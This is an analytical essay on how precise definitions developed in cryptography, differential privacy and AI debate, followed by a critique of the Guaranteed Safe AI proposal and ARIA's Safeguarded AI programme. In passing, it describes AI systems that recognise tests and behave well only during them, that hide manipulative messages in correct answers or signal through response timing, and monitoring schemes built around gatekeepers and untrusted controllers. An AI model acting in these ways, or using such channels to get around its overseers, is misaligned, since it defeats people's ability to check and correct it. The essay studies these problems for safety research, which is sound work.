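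Mutual information measures how much Y reveals about X in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. The eavesdropper initially lacks log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits about X. After seeing Y, the eavesdropper lacks nothing a third of the time and one bit two thirds of the time, or 0.667 bits on average. Y has therefore revealed about 0.92 bits, more than half of the secret.

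Correlation is easy to calculate, but it detects only linear relationships. If two signals are jointly normally distributed, zero correlation implies zero mutual information, so engineers who worked mostly with such signals could use the wrong definition for years without noticing.

Zero mutual information also has limits. It covers only the radio signal, so the device might still leak data through its heat or power consumption. Not every problem needs a True Name, either. Wentworth notes that markets and reputations gave people decent nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. But he adds that people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong, and that with a powerful AI system they might not notice the mistake until too late. His test for a True Name requires someone to show, by both proof and experiment, that systems which meet the definition also have the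 other properties people expect of the concept.

### Secrets

If "no leak" has to mean zero mutual information, most of the encryption that people rely on is worthless. The one-time pad meets this standard by combining each message with a random secret key of the same length, which the sender never reuses. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that shorter keys cannot meet it, so this kind of secrecy is too cumbersome for most purposes. Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, leaks everything by this standard, because an attacker with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message until one matched.

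An attack pointed towards a more useful definition. In 1979 Adi Shamir, Ron Rivest and Leonard Adleman described how two people could play poker over the telephone with encrypted cards. Each card is a number, and a player encrypts it by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime. Richard Lipton noticed that this preserves whether a number is a square. With the prime 7, for example, square numbers leave only the remainders 1, 2 and 4 (apart from 0), so these count as squares. Raising to the fifth power turns 2 into 4, which is also a square, and 3 into 5, which is also a non-square. A cheat could not read a face-down card but could learn whether its number was a square, which narrowed down the cards it could be.

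In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali asked for a method that hides all partial information about a message. Encryption is semantically secure if seeing the encrypted message barely improves an attacker's ability to efficiently compute anything about the original, except its length. The definition covers only what attackers can work out in a reasonable time, so it can apply to public-key encryption.

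Cryptographers usually prove the property in an equivalent form, as a game. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, the defender picks one at random and encrypts it, and the attacker guesses which one was encrypted. The method is secure if no efficient attacker guesses right noticeably more than half the time.

The game implies that secure public-key encryption has to be random, which few people would have expected from the word "secret". If a method always encrypts the same message in the same way, the attacker can encrypt both messages with the published key and see which result matches. Every such method therefore fails, however hard it is to reverse. In practice, someone who intercepted a vote encrypted this way could read it by encrypting "yes" and "no" and comparing the results.

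The usual proof technique is reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a mathematical problem experts believe is hard. Goldwasser and Micali built their method on the same property that had leaked information about the poker cards, namely whether a number is a square modulo another number. This is easy to determine when the modulus is a prime, but seems hard when it is the product of two large secret primes.

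The first version of the definition expresses what people want, while the version stated as a game with a winner is well suited to reductions. Because the two are equivalent, cryptographers can use the game without losing anything. Neither local robustness nor the first definition of power-seeking has a theorem showing that it is equivalent to a definition that expresses what people want.

In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), Phillip Rogaway argued that definitions changed cryptography more than new algorithms or proofs did. A security definition stated as a game is useful even to people who never prove anything, since anyone who wins the game has shown that a method is insecure.

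Semantic security covers only attackers who do nothing but listen. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt a recorded web session by sending the server about a million altered messages and noting which it rejected as badly formatted. Cryptographers had already defined a stronger property, which must hold even if the attacker can get any ciphertext decrypted except the target, and designers then began to take it more seriously.

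Koblitz and Menezes (2007) attacked the whole approach in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They thought that the word "proof" gave outsiders too much confidence, and one of their examples was OAEP, a popular method that was supposed to have the stronger property. Its proof appeared in 1994, and nobody reported the gap in it until Victor Shoup did in 2001. (Others then found a valid proof for the most common version.)

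They also complained about loose reductions. Suppose a proof turns an attacker that needs T steps into a program that solves the hard problem in 2⁴⁰ × T steps. If the problem takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the proof rules out only attackers that need fewer than 2⁶⁰ steps. A large organisation can run 2⁶⁰ steps, so the theorem is true but gives no protection at the key size people use. Proofs can also make a system less safe. Menezes found attacks on a key agreement protocol whose designer had left out a check because the proof seemed to make it unnecessary.

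These are good reasons to distrust particular proofs, but weaker objections to the definitions. People could find the gap in the OAEP proof because they agreed on what the proof was supposed to establish.

### Privacy

In the 1990s Massachusetts released hospital records of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney compared them with a voter list and found the governor's record from his date of birth, sex and postcode. She and Pierangela Samarati responded with k-anonymity, which requires each person in a published table to share such identifying details with at least k − 1 others. A publisher can achieve this by replacing exact ages with ranges, for example, and anyone can check the result by counting matching records.

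k-anonymity fails in simple ways. If four men in their thirties share a postcode and all four have heart disease, the table is 4-anonymous, yet anyone who knows that a neighbour is one of them learns his diagnosis. Two k-anonymous tables can also reveal a diagnosis when combined. Suppose a man visits two hospitals for the same illness, and each publishes a table. If his group of four has flu, asthma, diabetes and cancer in one table and cancer, gout, migraine and epilepsy in the other, anyone who can find his group in both learns that he has cancer.

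In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius suggested that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not have learned without it. This standard is the database equivalent of semantic security, and Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful database can meet it. In her example, someone already knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that reveals the average also reveals her height to them, even if it never contained her data.

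This is a clear case in which formalisation showed that people could not have what they had asked for. In the same year, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues published a weaker requirement in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Differential privacy, as they soon called it, requires that adding or removing one person's data make little difference to what anyone sees. A random procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

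P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

This compares two runs, so it is a kind of hyperproperty, and no single published table can satisfy or violate it. That is a large change from k-anonymity, which can be checked by looking at the table.

An old method for asking embarrassing questions satisfies the definition of differential privacy. Each person tosses a coin in private. After heads they answer truthfully, and after tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. For either response, the two probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Researchers can still estimate the true proportion p, since the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, but each answer is only weak evidence about the person who gave it.

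The definition also solves the two-hospital problem. If one release has privacy level ε₁ and a second, with independent randomness, has level ε₂, then the probability of any pair of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. Changing one record multiplies that product by at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the levels add. Someone who answers the embarrassing question twice, with fresh coin flips, has a ratio of 9 and an ε of about 2.2. A data holder can therefore set a total privacy level in advance and stop when the releases reach it.

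Dwork's change of aim is justified by more than provability, because people who run a database can control the effect of including someone's data but not what the public already knows. Still, the definition doesn't cover everything that people call privacy. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer and an insurer then charges a smoker more, the study has harmed the smoker without violating differential privacy. The definition also leaves ε open, so a system counts as differentially private at ε = 0.1, where the two probabilities differ by at most 11%, and also at ε = 10, where one can be 22,000 times the other.

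Text causes a different problem because someone has to decide what counts as one person's record. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that language doesn't divide cleanly into such records. If a woman tells a friend about her divorce, the friend may message five others about it, and none of those messages are hers. Suppose a company trains a language model with ε = 1 and treats each message as a record. If her divorce appears in ten messages, removing all ten can change the probability of an output by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 again. Treating everything one user wrote as a single record doesn't help, because other users wrote about her too. Whether the information is private also depends on who hears it. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people wrote for the public.

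The theorem about ε still holds for such a model. Treating a person as a row was natural when the data were hospital records, and people kept doing so after the data changed.

### Debate

AI debate is a proposal for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judges. Proponents hope that each debater will point out the other's mistakes until they reach a disagreement simple enough for a person to settle. For example, one system might write a long program, and the other might claim that it contains a bug. Each reply narrows the dispute, until the judge only has to check which version of a library is installed.

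Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei formalised AI safety via debate in 2018. In the usual version, one debater, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims, and her opponent, Bob, picks one he thinks is false. Alice splits that one too, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. With ten sub-claims at each of six levels, there are a million simple claims, but the judge checks only one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

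This proof requires Bob to find the false sub-claim. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a case where he can't, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice can support a false claim with a hundred sub-claims, all of which have to hold. Both debaters may know that at least one is false and still be unable to tell which. If Bob guesses, he will probably pick a true one and lose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that this problem arose by itself in experiments.

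The 2018 theorem is correct, but it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so no argument is obscure to them. This assumption removed the main difficulty, although it had seemed harmless.

The first repair, doubly-efficient debate, came in 2024. It guarantees that an honest debater with limited computing power can win, but Alice has to write out her complete argument in a form that people could judge. For the software, she must document every piece of the code. This removes much of debate's appeal, since she can no longer expand only the part in dispute.

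Prover-estimator debate brings back the splitting, but Bob now gives each sub-claim a probability instead of having to find a false one. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low. If she offers a hundred sub-claims and nobody can tell which is false, Bob can give each a probability of 99%. These probabilities imply that one sub-claim is false on average, which is enough to defeat the main claim. Alice can't win by disputing them, because she doesn't know where they are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can produce suitable probabilities without much more computing power than Alice has.

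But an honest Alice, whose hundred sub-claims are all true, now has difficulty too. Bob's 99% is wrong by only one percentage point for each sub-claim, which gives her little to challenge. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Without stability, the protocol may reject a true claim, but on average an honest Bob can still defeat false ones.

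The first definition of stability was wrong. It used the probability of a sub-claim given the answers to other sub-claims, and the main theorem contained an error. Three of the co-authors found the problem and changed the definition to use the probability of each sub-claim separately.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) then showed that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists already knew. Suppose Alice gives a yes-or-no answer to each sub-claim, and an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns these answers into a conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. If reversing the answers to a set of sub-claims would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight, over all sub-claims, that satisfies this condition.

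In the new protocol, Alice loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. The proof that the protocol works is short.

1. Suppose Alice's conclusion is false. Correcting all her false answers would change it.
2. Her false answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1.
3. So Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he has no idea which they are.

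Li and colleagues describe a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers, Alice counts 66 in favour, and the claim is false, then at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, because otherwise at least 50 correct papers would support the claim, which is a majority. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The table compares this with two more delicate arguments for a false claim.

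| Alice's argument | Chance that Bob picks a false answer | Chance over three such rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | at least 17 in 66 | about 1 in 59 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | at least 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 sub-claims are true, and all are necessary | at least 1 in 99 | about 1 in 970,000 |

In the first case, about 270 repetitions of the debate would expose Alice with 99% probability. In the others, it would take hundreds of thousands or millions.

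This protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, in which Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in a complicated way. Following the rules honestly is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question separately, not just on average. Li and colleagues proved that a protocol that can only put questions to the human judge needs a number of questions roughly proportional to ρᵈ for a debate with d rounds, so doing much better would require further assumptions about how people judge.

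Stability is a proof-generated definition, since its authors introduced it to make a theorem work and corrected it when the theorem failed. They also argue that, if people's judgements are imprecise, one should distrust an argument that fails when any of them is slightly off. This is persuasive for a survey of published papers, but less so for a long mathematical proof, in which every step has to hold and each may be beyond doubt. The protocol rejects such an argument unless Alice can find a less fragile way to make it.

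All these theorems also treat the judge's answer to the final, simple question as correct by definition. If people share a prejudice about such questions, an "honest" debater is one who agrees with it. There is some evidence that real debates still help judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three sets of experiments that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for one answer. Human and AI judges were less accurate with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than they were with debate. But these experiments test the general idea of debate more than the conditions in the theorems.

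*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules and tell the truth but still disclose information in the transcript that people did not want disclosed. Debate's guarantee concerns whether the judge reaches the right answer, and a debater may have other aims.

### Attackers and second chances

In all three fields, a concrete example exposed a flaw in an early definition. Lipton could tell squares from non-squares, two hospital tables together revealed a diagnosis, and Barnes described an argument that nobody could refute. Each example was small enough for other people to check, so the definition's supporters could not dismiss it as a difference of opinion. Each also suggested what the next definition had to rule out.

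Cryptographers and privacy researchers also had the advantage that outsiders attacked real systems for their own reasons. Bleichenbacher's attack worked on software in use, regardless of the designers' assumptions. When a method failed, people could replace it and carry on.

Alignment researchers have the first advantage to some extent. Debate is part of their field, and they also found the conflict among the requirements for a shutdown button by working through small examples on paper. These examples can test whether a definition matches its authors' intentions, but not whether a real agent would behave like the one in the model. Some researchers also expect that the first uncontrollable AI system would leave no chance for a second attempt.

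The choice of cases also favours formalisation, since semantic security and differential privacy are famous because they worked. Two of the failures here, k-anonymity and the first version of debate, are well known mainly because something better replaced them. There may be many definitions that nobody replaced because nobody tested them.

### Does agent foundations need experiments?

People in agent foundations disagree about whether their definitions need testing. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) places the field between mathematics and science. It studies something in the real world, but almost entirely with mathematical methods. Altair finds it hard to imagine how an experiment would help, and compares being asked about experiments to being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

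His main reason is that the agents he worries about don't exist yet, and existing models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. It would also be reckless to build a dangerous agent to study it. Besides, he thinks researchers already have the facts they need. A chemist has to collect data because many different laws of matter are conceivable, but people already know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work. They don't know what follows from these facts, for instance how many such systems would seek power.

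Altair's model is Alan Turing, who in 1936 worked out what machines can compute and, as far as Altair knows, did no experiments. Programming languages that could express any computation also came before machines that could run them. Altair concedes that Archimedes could not have done the same by pure thought, because finding the right concepts requires some experience of the subject. But Altair believes that researchers have enough experience of agents.

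Altair's account leaves out that Alonzo Church had defined computability in a completely different way, and that his definition and Turing's turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Such agreement between independent attempts is good evidence that they have captured something real. The definitions of trust in the work on self-modification don't agree in this way, because each is about something different.

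An anonymous critic of Altair's post argued that people remember elegant mathematics that later proves useful, because it makes a good story, and forget the far larger amount that never had a use. The critic added that computation may be one of the few intuitive ideas with a neat formal definition. The critic also pointed out that researchers can already study agents, namely humans and current AI models, and asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency about a superintelligence if it has no implications for either.

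Another commenter replied that most experiments are forgotten too. Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Turing machines and information theory all came from mathematical or philosophical thinking, and a few successes of that size could justify many failures. The critic agreed that thought experiments were valuable but said such theories succeeded because scientists later tested them and corrected or discarded the ones that failed.

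Neither side counted successes and failures, so the historical argument is inconclusive. The critic's last point is stronger because it doesn't depend on how often mathematics turns out to be useful. A mathematician can prove true theorems about the wrong object indefinitely without the proofs revealing the mistake.

The dispute continued in *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy* (2026), where the blogger IanWS worried that researchers were turning metaphors into mathematics. His example is a series of posts by Andrew Critch about boundaries. It begins with an employee who keeps work separate from private life, an idea IanWS finds useful. Critch later formalises a boundary as an approximate Markov blanket, roughly a set of variables that carries all the influence between the inside of a system and the outside. IanWS suspects that this gives false precision to something inherently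 approximate.

Semantic security suggests how one might settle such a case. Its precise definition was useful because it had implications that the word "secret" did not, such as the need for randomness. One could similarly ask whether Critch's definition implies anything about employees, cells or AI systems that people would not have guessed from the metaphor, and then check whether any such implication is true.

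In the comments, one reader used the streetlight metaphor against the experimenters. This reader argued that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so it is better to spend decades trying to invent a torch that shines through walls than to map everything under the street lamps. Another reader agreed that such experiments are impossible but disagreed that current systems provide almost no information, because what people build now affects which of the many conceivable kinds of superintelligence they will get. The first reader replied that an AI system might invent a new kind of AI that has little in common with today's.

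*Bunk in AF* (2026) rejects the compromise that agent foundations needs more contact with data. It argues that if a general theory of agency is possible, it will be as self-contained as the theory of computation, and if not, people should stop calling their work agent foundations and do ordinary empirical research. This may be right about a finished theory, since building a faster computer doesn't improve Turing's theorems. But researchers in agent foundations are still choosing their definitions, and at that stage examples from outside the mathematics helped in every case described above.

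A general theory of agency may not exist. In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth (2026), who works in the field, puts the chance that researchers are wrong to say, as they often do, that they lack the basic concepts at about 65%. Economics, statistics, game theory and other subjects already have a great deal to offer on agency. Wyeth compares agency to life. Biologists have general principles such as evolution, but living things work in many different ways, and no single elegant theory covers them all. He expects the same of agents with limited computing power.

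One commenter objected that flaws in the current theory, which treats agents as maximising expected utility, are clues to a better one, as puzzles about space and time were before Einstein. Wyeth answered that making AI safe is more like landing on the moon than like inventing relativity, because the aim is a particular result. He agreed that people lack the concepts needed for alignment, but thought this narrower claim was more useful. Without first explaining agency in general, one can ask what it means for a system to reliably accept correction.

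If Wyeth is right, there may be no True Name for "agent", only several definitions for different purposes. It would be useful to know this for certain. Dwork's theorem gave privacy researchers a reason to stop pursuing Dalenius's goal. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) argues that agent foundations has no comparable result, and that people who make no progress give up without showing that the task is impossible.

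The most practical suggestion, from a commenter on IanWS's post who had given a talk on the field, was to test the mathematics of agency on language models. Since 2014, researchers have developed mathematics that is supposed to apply to any agent, and since 2022 they have had language models that can at least imitate agents. They could look inside a model to see whether it updates its beliefs as a logical inductor does, or whether it organises the world into the concepts that Wentworth's theory predicts. The commenter had found few attempts, and most of these only asked models how they would act in famous thought experiments. He would welcome a failure as much as a success, provided that someone worked out why the mathematics did not apply.

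## Can safety be specified first and proved afterwards?

Researchers can also first specify what harm an AI system must not do to the world, then look for a way to prove that it won't. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes this for powerful AI systems in general. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy, whose 2013 work drew attention to image changes that are too small to see but make neural networks misclassify the image.

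Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone will never give enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got round its safety measures within a day. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare the situation to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

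Their framework has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For an AI system that helps to run an electricity grid, the specification might require the chance of a blackout in the next hour to stay below one in a million. The world model would describe how power flows, how demand varies and how equipment fails. When the AI system proposes an action, the verifier uses the world model to check whether the action meets the specification, which doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system itself. A gatekeeper blocks the action if it fails the check.

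Under this demanding definition, the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. But Dalrymple and colleagues allow many ways to build each part, and rank them by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Part | Low on the scale | In the middle | At the top |
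|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited (3) | No model, because the specification covers all possible worlds (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | A panel of human judges (1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise (3) | Everything people might want, in all contexts (7) |
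| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests (1) | Random testing that would eventually cover every input (6) | A sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read (10) |

They want a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. But better proof techniques raise only the verifier's level, so a level-10 proof of a level-3 specification shows very reliably that a limited property holds.

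### Allowing for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to contain errors and want the guarantee to reflect this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that someone has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, this is only 37%, even though the proof contains no mistake. Reaching 99.9% would require an ε of about one in a million, and the evidence for that figure would have to come from outside the proof.

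They recommend modelling things that nobody can predict well, such as human behaviour, by listing what might happen without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to check every possibility. Suppose a delivery robot needs two seconds and at most 4 metres to stop, and pedestrians never move faster than 3 metres a second. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 11 metres, it will stop before it can hit them, whatever they do. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that could happen, along with much that won't. Like interval bounds on a neural network, it can be too loose to use; this robot, for example, would never move on a busy pavement.

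The specification is harder to loosen in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on countless facts about that person, and people disagree about what counts as harm. One could use a measurable substitute for harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to it.

### From "no harmful sequence" to a formal requirement

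One example is the machine that makes DNA to order. DNA is a string made up of four kinds of chemical letter. Someone could order the genes of a deadly virus, so people want to be sure that no machine makes a harmful sequence.

In the example, the machine must reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other dangerous substances, and accept useful ones. An AI system checks that the risk from each sequence stays below a cautious limit r. In symbols, the safety half of this is:

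for every sequence s that the machine makes, P(harm | s) ≤ r.

Nobody has defined the harm in this example, although it looks formal. Its world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which is a large part of what medical researchers are still trying to discover. The harm also depends on the customer, since a laboratory may need part of a virus to make a vaccine against it.

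In a long critique of the framework, Andrew Dickson argued that precisely predicting how a new virus will affect people requires simulating the virus and a whole human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell, made of two billion atoms, for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, made the same complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that a machine that could verify its DNA as safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

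Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by one of the framework's co-authors, answers that a guarantee doesn't require a precise prediction. A virus has to enter a cell to infect someone. So one could take every protein that the virus's genes encode and every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. The requirement becomes:

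for every viral protein v and every surface protein h, v cannot use h to get into the cell.

If this holds, the virus can't infect people, and showing this doesn't require simulating a human body. This is another sound overapproximation, and Ammann accepts that it would also forbid some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

However, the new requirement covers only infection. Some snake venoms contain proteins that paralyse muscles by blocking receptors on the outside of cells, and the genes for these would pass, as would a virus that destroys crops. Someone would also have to model all the protein pairs without ever ruling out a dangerous one. Ammann wants to go further, preparing antibodies against every protein that might help a virus into a cell and refusing to make any sequence for which no antibody works. She admits this is too hard at present.

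Steve Omohundro, another co-author, avoids the biology. In a comment on Ammann's article, he proposes that a biosafety board draw up a list W of approved sequences. Then the requirement is simply:

for every sequence s that the machine makes, s is in W.

Programmers could use existing methods to prove that the machine's software allows only sequences on the board's approved list, although engineers would also have to stop people from tampering with the hardware. But the board would decide what is safe, and the proof would show only that the machine follows the board's list. The list would also delay research. There are more than a trillion possible sequences of just 20 letters, so almost anything new would need approval.

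Omohundro says that he and his colleagues never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 example, in which an AI agent verifies the risk of each sequence. His proposal may still be the best of these. If anybody can make anything with today's machines, as he says, a machine that provably obeys a fallible board would be a clear improvement.

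Dalrymple and colleagues mention another easy target, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Here the list contains forbidden sequences, so it doesn't delay research, but an attacker can get around it by changing a few letters. One could also forbid every sequence within a fixed number of changes, which amounts to a norm ball around each pathogen. But the number of changes is a poor guide to harm, just as pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Most amino acids have several codes in DNA, so an attacker can change many letters and still get the same protein, while changing one letter can alter what a protein does.

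So there is no usable world model for the requirement that expresses the concern, and the requirements engineers could prove today rely on whoever writes the list to judge what is harmful.

### Which objections survive?

Several of the critics' objections are to things the framework doesn't require. Dickson thought its advocates were promising failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme discussed below, replied that the specification can itself contain probabilities, so the aim is to keep a risk below a stated level. Hatfield-Dodds objected that even a small language model is far too large to verify. Ammann agrees, but the gatekeeper checks what the AI system proposes, not the system's internal workings.

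Dickson also argued that proofs about the world would need complete data on its starting state. Google's scientists spent years mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. On this point the reply is convincing: predicting a temperature exactly would take a lot of data, but one can often show that it will stay below 50 degrees without knowing much about the starting conditions.

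The objection that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world is harder to answer. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check for design errors in the lander's computer system, but nobody proved anything about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. Hatfield-Dodds argues that people who prove a system safe according to a world model still have to convince others that the model matches the world, so the problem remains and they have "just moved it around a bit". He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

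Ammann and her co-authors have several answers. One is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them where others can check them. Hatfield-Dodds's alternative also relies on such assumptions, since anyone who asks what could go wrong has some picture of how the world works. Stating assumptions is an advantage, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

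Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people can't read. They themselves say that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both understandable and highly accurate.

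Another answer is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a safer backup when events depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if one had a real guarantee. This isn't quite fair, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. Ammann's example of a good-enough model is the simulation Google DeepMind used to train a table-tennis robot, which represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but as she notes, nobody has a certified limit on the simulation's errors. The example is awkward for her case because it is evidence that simple models can be useful, which few people doubted, and not that they can support proofs.

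She also describes a way to avoid specifying safety in full. An untrusted controller runs a system while a simple, cautious one stands by. The verifier only checks that for the next two steps or so, the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety, so it doesn't have to show that the untrusted controller is safe over the long run. If the check fails, the cautious controller takes over at once. This makes the proof much shorter. The method suits a power grid or a chemical plant, provided the cautious controller works, but not DNA, because no backup can recall a virus after someone has released it.

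Ammann accepts the objection about scope. She writes that the approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what particular people do. She doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open. The 2024 examples were broader and included systems that give medical advice and household robots that must not let people come to harm. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood areas when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and about powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are needed. This seems to be the most damaging of the surviving objections. It means that proofs about grids, though no less valuable, are weaker support for the original proposal than they first appear.

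One idea for dealing with human psychology is to limit how many bits of information an AI system can send people, which shows how far a specification can shift towards what people can count. A clever AI system might hide a manipulative message in a correct answer. To prevent this, Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter proposed treating people as safe from manipulation as long as an AI system sends them fewer than N bits in total. Nobody knows what N should be, and the same commenter pointed out that a system could send extra information by varying how quickly it answers.

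Finally, Dickson asked how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware, which help but require trust in whoever makes the hardware. The problem is still open, and she now lists it among the questions her programme has to work on.

Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down co-authorship of the 2024 paper, called the whole proposal "vaporware", a product that is announced but never delivered. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that projects already under way, many with British government funding, would test it.

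### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million, with David Dalrymple as the first director. ARIA originally planned to build a gatekeeper from scientific world models and mathematical proofs, and to offer guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Some teams would create a formal language for world models and specifications, others would train AI systems to use it, and others would test the result on real problems, such as balancing energy networks and designing clinical trials. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) mentions nine teams for this last part. One of them interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building its models.

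Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, says ARIA also hoped the demonstrations would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning part of the plan, for which ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives his reasons. For a year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought AI companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. The £18 million went to the formal tools instead. Dalrymple widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software and hardware, and suggested a formally verified firewall as a demonstration.

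ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let the existing projects finish. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and her thesis makes cybersecurity the initial focus. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists eight new projects sharing £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones.

ARIA gives several reasons for the change. Dalrymple says that the programme needs results sooner because AI will change society sooner than he had expected. He also says that researchers get feedback faster in information technology. Ammann adds that countries have become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers. The programme page also says that ARIA had hoped dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that this hope has proved wrong.

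These last two reasons undermine the original design. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that have to pass through it. If anyone can download a dangerous model and run it without a gatekeeper, it makes sense to strengthen the things the model might attack. The programme therefore changed both the system to be verified and the property to be proved. The original plan was to show that an AI system's actions were unlikely to cause harm, but a proof is now more likely to show that a piece of software lacks certain weaknesses, whoever attacks it.

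AI systems that write proofs would greatly reduce the verifier's work. Ammann expects that as this happens, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will need to check those most carefully. The firewall's specification, for example, might require that every message it lets through come from someone with the right key. A verified firewall would stop an attacker without the key, but would pass on a disastrous command from someone who had stolen it. ARIA is funding tools that look for such cases and show them to people, and research on how the public should decide which risks a specification allows. The programme still has a specification gap, but a smaller one than in the DNA example, because engineers can describe what a firewall should do without first explaining human disease.

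### Why software?

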